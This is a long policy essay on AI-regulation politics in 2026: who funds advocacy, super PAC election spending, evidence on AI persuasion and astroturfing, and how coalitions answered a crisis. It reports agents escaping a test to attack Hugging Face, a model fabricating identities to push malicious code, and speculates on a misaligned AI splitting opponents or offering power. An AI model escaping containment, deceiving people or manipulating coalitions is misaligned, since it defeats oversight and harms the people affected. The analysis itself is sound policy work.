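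Some criticism of safety groups' money is fair, because they pay for more of the public conversation than a casual viewer might guess. ControlAI, a British safety group, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. A fellowship in Berkeley asked creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Viewers should know who paid, even though paid creators don't necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made a sponsored video with ControlAI, says he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us."

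Critics also point out that Anthropic, which supports regulation, received early investment from some of the safety movement's main donors. Industry super PACs argue that the rules these donors want would favor Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cozy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. Ethics scholars have made this complaint for years.

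Hidden funding also harms honest groups. *Poisoning the Well*, a survey experiment by Edward Walker and Andrew Le, found that people who learned of an advocacy group's secret sponsor trusted advocacy groups in general less. If this holds for AI, the child-safety coalition and Humans First both made it easier to dismiss the next group of worried parents as a front, the first by keeping OpenAI's involvement secret and the second by staying silent about its origins.

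### Election spending

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It borrowed its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which collected a very large sum, punished opponents of the industry's preferred rules, and helped allies and potential allies in both parties. Leading the Future has separate affiliates for Democrats and Republicans. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported.

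Two networks campaigned against it. Public First, which Brad Carson co-founded, wants stricter regulation. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with backing from tech workers, campaigns for workers' rights as well as safety rules.

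The figures for the two large networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the results with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled. The Guardrails Alliance figures come from TechCrunch's reporting, summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

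| Network | Spending in the 2026 elections | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million against each of two candidates, and $300,000 for a third | Both of its targets lost, and the third candidate won |

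The race that mattered most to all sides was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" other lawmakers into leaving AI alone. This is plausible, since Bores was not a frontrunner when the group targeted him, and Fairshake had worked by frightening legislators. Leading the Future says Bores's law would hold back American innovation and that Congress should set one national standard. Donors commonly spend money against candidates they disagree with, and Public First's donors do too.

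Bores's side spent nearly twice the $8 million spent against him, so his loss doesn't show that the money beat him. The tactic was meant to divide Leading the Future's opponents, but it divided the network's own side and drove away some of its supporters. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. The defeat also mobilized safety advocates.

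Both large networks then pulled back. They spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). They had good reason to be cautious. Fairshake had faced few angry voters because, as Weigel pointed out, only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency. But by Election Day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas Republican for "promoting American technology investment" and never directly mentioned AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

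Leading the Future's 41 victories look better than they are, because many of the winners were in safe seats and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Some of the winners also disagree with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation. This is a weakness of side payments generally, since a candidate who accepts help without making a promise is free to take positions the donors oppose.

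Safety groups use many of the same methods. Public First also has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans, and safety organizations have recruited partisans on both sides, including the founders of Humans First. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee in her primary against the candidate Bernie Sanders backed, which may have widened a rift among people who want AI regulated. Its stated aim was to elect someone who would regulate AI. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has since promised rules on chatbots. But Sanders's supporters could fairly point out that much of the money behind her came from an AI company.

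Guardrails Alliance spent part of its money against a sitting Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, and helped his challenger defeat him. In October, the group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). That is also a threat, though it was made openly and voters may like its purpose better. A Democrat who supports only modest rules could now face attacks from the industry for going too far and from Guardrails for not going far enough.

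Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028, and it can get what it wants without winning most of its races. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He meant this as advice to build a broad coalition, but the 60-vote threshold also lets 41 senators block a bill, and an opponent may need to win over only the last few of them.

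## What AI systems could add to wedge tactics

A lobbyist can already split a coalition with a divisive question or a separate deal. AI might make four parts of this easier: persuading people, tailoring messages to each group, posing as many people, and offering money or help. In nearly all the relevant experiments, researchers told an AI system what to argue for, so the results apply directly to people who use AI as a tool. They would apply to a misaligned AI only if it wanted to divide its opponents, which none of these experiments tested.

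### Persuasive skill

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

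Powerful organizations may not be the only ones able to use AI to persuade people. Extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people on ten British policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

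| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. It sent 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Defenders should therefore expect a large number of plausible claims. A dispute such as the one over data centers' water use is an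 easy target because a resident might need days to check what a chatbot wrote in ten minutes.

The amount of information a chatbot gives may not fully explain how persuasive it is. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people. Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety groups, paid for the work. GPT-4.1, one of the models they tested, became less persuasive when they told it to concentrate on information. Chatbots also raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. That comparison favors the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most.

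Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 presidential election, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. If party loyalty makes people harder to persuade, it may be easier to use AI to inflame a dispute about facts than to change whom people are willing to ally with.

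The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their contests with human experts five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A wedge doesn't always have to last, though, because a temporary effect can be enough to sway a single decision, such as a union vote.

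The number of people an AI reaches matters at least as much as its skill. If 5% of a union's members had one of these conversations, average opinion across the union would move by about 0.6 points that day, and only 0.1 points would remain months later. An opponent could instead concentrate on the dozen or so officials who decide whether the union stays in a coalition. These officials know the subject, so they would probably be harder to persuade, and AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue.

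An opponent may only need to get people who already agree with them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The effect came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Someone trying to defeat a data center moratorium could likewise use AI to get electricians who already oppose it to write to their senators.

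### Messages fitted to each group

There is only weak evidence for the common fear that AI will learn what each person cares about and find the perfect argument. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models participants' own explanations of their opinions, and trained others on details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

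The best-known result on the other side comes from debates in which GPT-4 received demographic information about its opponent. It was more persuasive than a human debater about two-thirds of the time, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). But this comparison doesn't show how much the information helped, since AI is often more persuasive than people even when it has no such information.

Bad targeting can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. The groups that worry about AI are easy to misjudge. Mike Mullen, for example, does not want to race China to superintelligence, though someone might assume he does because he is a retired admiral.

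These experiments measured whether a message brought people closer to the AI's position, but someone trying to split a coalition might be happy to push people further away. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates seemed the most open to persuasion, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. A campaign seeking votes would count that entrenchment as a failure, but it would suit an opponent who wanted nurses and electricians to stop compromising. The finding is exploratory, and nobody has tested it on real allies.

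An opponent could also tell each group a different story about the others. An AI system could do this well in much less time than a lobbyist would need. The simplest defense is for allies to show each other what they receive, since contradictory promises are hard to maintain once people compare them.

### Many false participants

AI can also imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. People could often spot older networks of fake accounts because the accounts repeated the same text. A coalition targeted by the newer kind might suddenly face many angry "members" demanding that it expel an ally.

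Researchers have shown that AI accounts can take part in a real forum. Over four months, they covertly ran 34 of them on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, many of them tailored to a user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity or politics. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyzes the comments, notes that the users had not consented. But posting comments on a forum is much easier than turning its members against each other.

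Two studies offer some evidence on whether a message persuades more when it comes from several AI agents. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with them. They changed their opinions less on questions of value, and some held their views more firmly when the agents sounded scripted or coordinated. The participants knew they were talking to AI, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to three agents they took for colleagues. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), a simulation that used AI agents in place of people, found no reliable advantage in spreading the same amount of exposure over several sources.

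Coordinated false participants are a credible threat, but the size of that threat is unknown. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still listed, as a question for future research, the conditions under which they become influential.

False participants may have more influence on officials than on the public, because officials often count comments, and an agency that treats the count as public opinion is easy to fool. In 2025, air regulators in Southern California scrapped a proposed clean air rule after receiving more than 20,000 comments against it through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, as GovTech reported. The agency wrote to about 175 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied said they hadn't sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000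 comments were false, and CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

An AI system has also invented people without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an Anthropic model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. The model was trying to complete its assigned task, so this is not evidence of a plan to divide political opponents.

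### Offers of money and help

A side payment works only if the recipient believes it will arrive. A company can make that promise believable because it can sign a contract and has a bank account and a reputation to lose. A misaligned AI has no legal personhood, so it would have to work through a human or a company. A person using AI wouldn't have this problem, and although they could offer only what they could already afford, AI would let them negotiate with fifty groups at once and learn which would leave the coalition for the smallest payment.

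An AI may be able to offer help more easily than money. It could draft legal papers or research a bill within minutes, and the recipient could judge the work before agreeing to anything. This help would matter far more to a nonprofit with one employee than to a union with 900,000 members. A group that came to rely on it might hesitate to support a demand to switch the AI off.

The most a misaligned AI could offer a group is a share of the benefits once the AI had gained power. This offer is also the least believable, because nobody could force the AI to keep its word. A careful group would notice that it was giving up its protection for a promise, but a desperate or greedy one might still accept.

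There is hardly any direct evidence about such offers. In the British test, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These AI systems were helping each other with a task, which is very different from buying off a union. For now, it is sensible to take the same precautions as with lobbyists, by asking who is behind a free service and telling allies about any offer with conditions.

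### Reasons to doubt that AI would matter much

The groups already fall out without anyone using AI to divide them, as the breakup of Humans First and the unions' quarrel over data centers showed. If old methods work this well, AI may add little except lower costs.

People also have limited attention. Researchers paid participants to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot, and few people would do that for a campaign that contacted them uninvited. Chatbots that aren't trying to persuade anyone seem to have little effect on people's opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an ordinary conversation moved them by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The chatbots' own stated opinions moved more, by 1.2 points.

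This is a good argument against expecting campaign chatbots to convert people en masse. It is weaker against a misaligned AI that people already use every day, because it wouldn't need to find an audience. The same model might advise both a nurses' union and an electricians' union. No lobbyist has that kind of access to both sides, and some users are also attached to the AI. Groups could protect themselves by checking important advice with a different company's model or with a person.

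Warnings can make AI messages less persuasive, depending on what they reveal. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers haven't found that labeling a message as AI-generated reduces its effect. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment from July, found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade did. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a stronger warning on 2,144 people who held a mistaken belief about economics. Telling them that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. The chatbot was arguing for the consensus among economists, so a warning like this can also make accurate arguments less persuasive.

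Exposure might even unite the groups. After the *Los Angeles Times* investigated the comments on the clean air rule, environmental and public health groups jointly demanded an investigation, according to California Environmental Voters' *Advocates call on CA attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate*. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers soon made the same demand. These groups already wanted clean air, so they had few differences to set aside. Still, an AI caught turning unions against safety researchers would give both a common enemy and support the researchers' warnings about AI.

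But exposure also makes people suspicious of real allies. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers placed a bot in some online networks of people. In those networks, 51% of participants said they had interacted with a bot, but so did 22% in the control group. An opponent could exploit this suspicion without creating any fake accounts, by claiming that the other side's protesters aren't real.

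### AI that helps opponents agree

Several experiments have used AI to bring people together. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects the opinions of a group's members, drafts a statement that all of them might endorse, and revises it in response to their criticism. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups ended up less divided, and that the results held in a representative British sample.

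After receiving the criticisms, the system gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. That would be a flaw in an election, but it could help a coalition, because a small member that feels ignored can leave.

AI can also improve a conversation without changing what anyone believes. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online discussion an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. The other person thought the conversation was better, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak. Neither changed their position on the policy, but allies don't need to. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that added missing arguments to a chat. It worked about as well when participants knew it was AI, so a coalition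 could ban undisclosed bots and still use a disclosed one.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read an AI mediator's drafts and respond to them. Better wording also won't replace the income of an electrician who is out of work. The groups would also have to agree on whose AI to use. Many ethics scholars would distrust one from OpenAI, and people who fear a misaligned AI have an obvious reason not to let an AI write their demands.

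## Whether the groups could act together in a crisis

Events in the second half of 2026 partly tested whether the groups could act together in a crisis. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company's computers, and by mid-September people from all six groups had joined the argument over what to do about AI. The crisis was fairly mild, because the break-in apparently hurt nobody and OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

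### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. According to Reuters reporting quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, they began escaping on July 9 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, on July 11. They were trying to score higher on the test. OpenAI took about a week to notice and told the public on July 21.

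For five weeks, people argued about the attack on Hugging Face based on early accounts that described one or two agents. Then, in late August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after three investigators had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and about 1,200 had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

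### Who responded and what they asked for

| Date | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| By July 23 | Timnit Gebru, the Future of Life Institute and Representative Greg Casar | Accountability for OpenAI; Casar also wanted mandatory testing and disclosure |
| July 27 | Nvidia and an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations | Open AI tools for defending against attacks |
| July 28 | AI company employees | International work on ways to slow automated AI research |
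| July 31 | More than 40 consumer, climate, civil rights and safety groups | An investigation by Congress |
| September 4 | The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws | Cooperation among AI companies to prevent a catastrophe |
| September 15 | Ten House members from both parties | Quick passage of rules on AI oversight and security |
| September 16 | Twenty safety, consumer and family groups | Binding federal standards that states can exceed |

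Ethics scholars and safety advocates responded within two days, and both blamed OpenAI. Gebru called the company's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and complained that reporters were discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand transparency and stronger safeguards rather than admire the chemical. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes both Gebru and Chaudhry.

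They agreed much less about what had happened. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the escape. She thinks OpenAI benefits from attributing autonomy and intent to its models because this excuses the company and makes its product look unstoppable. Some members of the public went further and called the incident a marketing stunt. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that AI companies are responsible for their models and also don't fully control them.

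Newton is right, and METR's later findings support him. Careless engineering can explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them then worked together on an attack that nobody had ordered. The dispute matters because a more careful company could safely keep training stronger models if carelessness was the whole problem, but even careful companies may need to stop if capable agents are hard for anyone to contain. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken out of test environments three times, though a skeptic could still say that both companies were careless.

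The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signers a day after it appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked for the ability to slow development, not for a pause, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter was about AI that does AI research, so its organizers had probably planned it before the break-in. But the break-in did affect Sam Altman, long a leading advocate of faster development. After it forced OpenAI to pause its own training, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

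The broadest early response was an open letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Its signers included the Future of Life Institute, Friends of the Earth, the Black Voters Matter Fund and the National Association of Voice Actors. Asking for an investigation is a good way to unite people who disagree about the facts, since Khlaaf and Chaudhry could each expect its findings to support their view. But the signers leaned left, and Republicans controlled Congress.

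Nvidia moved faster than the groups did. During the attack, Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself because the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities before release, so it used Chinese open models. Nvidia's alliance presented this as an argument for open models. Newton thought the alliance was mostly a lobbying effort, but the argument is still awkward for safety advocates, because a restriction meant to prevent misuse had hindered the victim. It is presumably awkward for hawks too, because the victim had to rely on Chinese models.

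### Coxon, Sanders and Bannon

The largest political reaction came in September, about seven weeks after the disclosure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown within days. They and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Boston 25 News). President Trump called the fears a hoax.

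The company leaders had other reasons to speak up. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to want influence over the rules they would face. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that people were once again discussing existential risk while neglecting military AI that already helps to kill people. This is the distraction argument, which is stronger here than usual because a few powerful companies were trying to set the agenda.

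On September 15 the Future of Life Institute brought Coxon, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon together at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people came. The announced speakers included Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the evangelical leader Walter Kim (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

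Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted the president to act alone, because Congress would take too long. Bannon also wanted curbs on exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) saw "little sign of agreement" between the two men on regulation. Their plans are partly compatible, because a president could use chips as leverage to get a treaty. But inspectors could hardly check a treaty without sharing some technical knowledge with China, which Bannon's curbs might hinder.

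The events seemed to change what some labor leaders were willing to say. Later that month Weingarten said that warnings of rogue agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. In the spring, Brian Merchant had found that such talk alienated parts of the labor left. Weingarten leads only one union, though a large one.

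Security specialists and hawks responded differently. In Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face hack may affect the geopolitics*, Vinh Nguyen called the break-in "another bolt of lightning" but said people in the field had expected it. Senator Josh Hawley began an investigation, while Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency session to regulate AI.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden incident that draws attention to a problem and opens a chance for new policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods usually develop separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, often briefly. Advocates who already have a proposal can present it as the solution, while those who start drafting after the event may finish too late.

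Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes helped an organized community of scientists and engineers press Congress for measures to reduce future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable community, so Congress talked mostly about relief. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power argued over what the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had proved.

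The Exxon Valdez oil spill is an encouraging example for opponents of preemption. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills, partly because members disagreed about overriding stricter state laws. The tanker spilled roughly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law, and it let states keep their stricter rules. Lawmakers could move that fast because they had years of drafts to work from.

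A few case studies can't prove that preparation causes success, and an oil spill gives campaigners advantages that the AI break-in didn't. Television viewers could see the dead birds, while OpenAI largely controlled what the public learned about the break-in and when.

Still, the response in 2026 resembled Kingdon's description. By August, lawmakers were citing the break-in to support several remedies, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring "kill switches" that would let developers shut their models down quickly. Jay Obernolte wanted more resources for the government's AI testing center, and Lori Trahan wanted Congress to pass their FRONTIER Act.

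In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill requiring kill switches. He revived the idea in September 2026, when he told state agencies to recommend rules on kill switches and outside evaluations by November 16. Neither of the main candidates to succeed him would commit to the idea, and the Republican, Steve Hilton, called kill switches "a gimmick", according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026).

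The ten House members who wanted quick action wrote that Congress "may not receive another warning shot." FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Johnson then canceled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted through the elections. The AI-related bill closest to a vote that week was ready and popular, but it would have protected consumers from data centers' electricity costs and had nothing to do with escaped agents.

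### The bills before Congress

By mid-September, 20 organizations had agreed on minimum demands for any Senate bill. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules. The signers included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, but no union, church or artists' organization.

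Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the kill-switch bill and the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar announced in September. Its last column is a judgment about how well each proposal would suit the groups, not a list of endorsements.

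| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Fit with the groups' demands |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Falls short of the September letter |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Suits safety advocates, and resembles what Bannon and other Trump allies requested in May |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Suits safety advocates and ethics scholars; many hawks would object to the limits |
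| Lieu and Moran's bill | Kill switches | Suits nearly everyone, but does little by itself |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Suits people who want a halt; most hawks would oppose it |

These demands are more compatible than the groups making them. Congress could put release approval, evaluators and kill switches in a single law. Liability would address Gebru's complaint that OpenAI had escaped blame, without anyone having to decide whether the models had "gone rogue". The permanent ban is harder to combine with the rest because many safety researchers would eventually want to build superintelligence if they could make it safe.

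Unions and artists would get less, because none of these main provisions deals with layoffs or copyright. A union that backed them would be helping other people, much as SAG-AFTRA did when it endorsed California's vetoed safety bill. An opponent could offer such allies a deal that benefits them directly. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, has already ruled out one such deal, telling Curi that parents would not accept a good law on children's online safety in exchange for a bad AI law.

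Timing is another problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### An invented crisis

Suppose an AI company discovers copies of its newest model running on rented computers in four countries. The company didn't put them there and doesn't know how many others exist. Hospitals, schools and the armed forces use the same model for ordinary work.

In the fast version, the copies break into more computers every hour, and people have a few days to stop them. In the slow version, the copies quietly earn money from online work, and the company discloses a little more every few weeks. The groups would face the same four questions in both versions, but different disagreements would matter.

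| Question | Main difficulty over days | Main difficulty over months |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Some people think it is a publicity stunt | Safety researchers and ethics scholars disagree over who should investigate |
| Who is at fault? | Little, if the groups agree to wait | Little, since most groups would blame the company |
| What should people switch off? | Hawks fear disabling American systems first | Hawks fear losing the lead, and building trades fear losing work |
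| Who decides? | Much of the left distrusts the president | Congress, the states and China all have a claim |

### If the groups had days

At first, only the company would have the records of what happened, and its early account might be as incomplete as OpenAI's was. METR has proposed a narrow initial investigation to establish basic facts quickly, because a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The groups could jointly say that a company had lost track of a system it built without agreeing on whether the model had "escaped". Khlaaf and Yudkowsky could probably both accept that statement.

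The groups could put off assigning blame until the emergency had passed, provided someone preserved the evidence. Ethics scholars might fear that the company would then never face consequences. A public promise to keep all the records and hold an inquiry would give them some reason to be patient.

Deciding what to switch off would be much harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them itself. A developer's kill switch might not work on copies running elsewhere. Cloud companies would have to find and disconnect those copies, with help from foreign governments, possibly including China's. The curbs Bannon wants on exchanges with China could make it harder to ask for that help.

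The company might also have to suspend the copies that hospitals and schools use, in case they had the same fault. After the July attack, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar asked in its *Oversight letter to OpenAI* whether OpenAI was using the same versions for other purposes. Nurses would need warning before a hospital lost its software. Hawks would worry about losing military systems while China kept its own, though they might support a shutdown sooner than anyone else if they saw the model as an intruder. People who think AI may be conscious would probably accept suspending the model more readily than deleting it, but someone would then have to guard the stored copy.

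Only the company, the cloud providers and national leaders could act within days. Bannon's case for executive action is persuasive in a crisis this fast, since Congress might not be in session. But Sanders's supporters would have to accept emergency orders from a president who called earlier warnings a hoax, and some of Trump's supporters might believe him if he called this one a hoax too. In a fast crisis, the left–right rift is therefore more dangerous than the loud quarrel between safety and ethics.

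The groups couldn't order anyone to act. They could help people believe the warning and put up with the disruption, and a pastor or shop steward might be more convincing than the chief executive whose product had caused the crisis. The electricians' union also has members at power companies who know how to disconnect a building safely. The groups could do all this much better if they had exchanged phone numbers beforehand.

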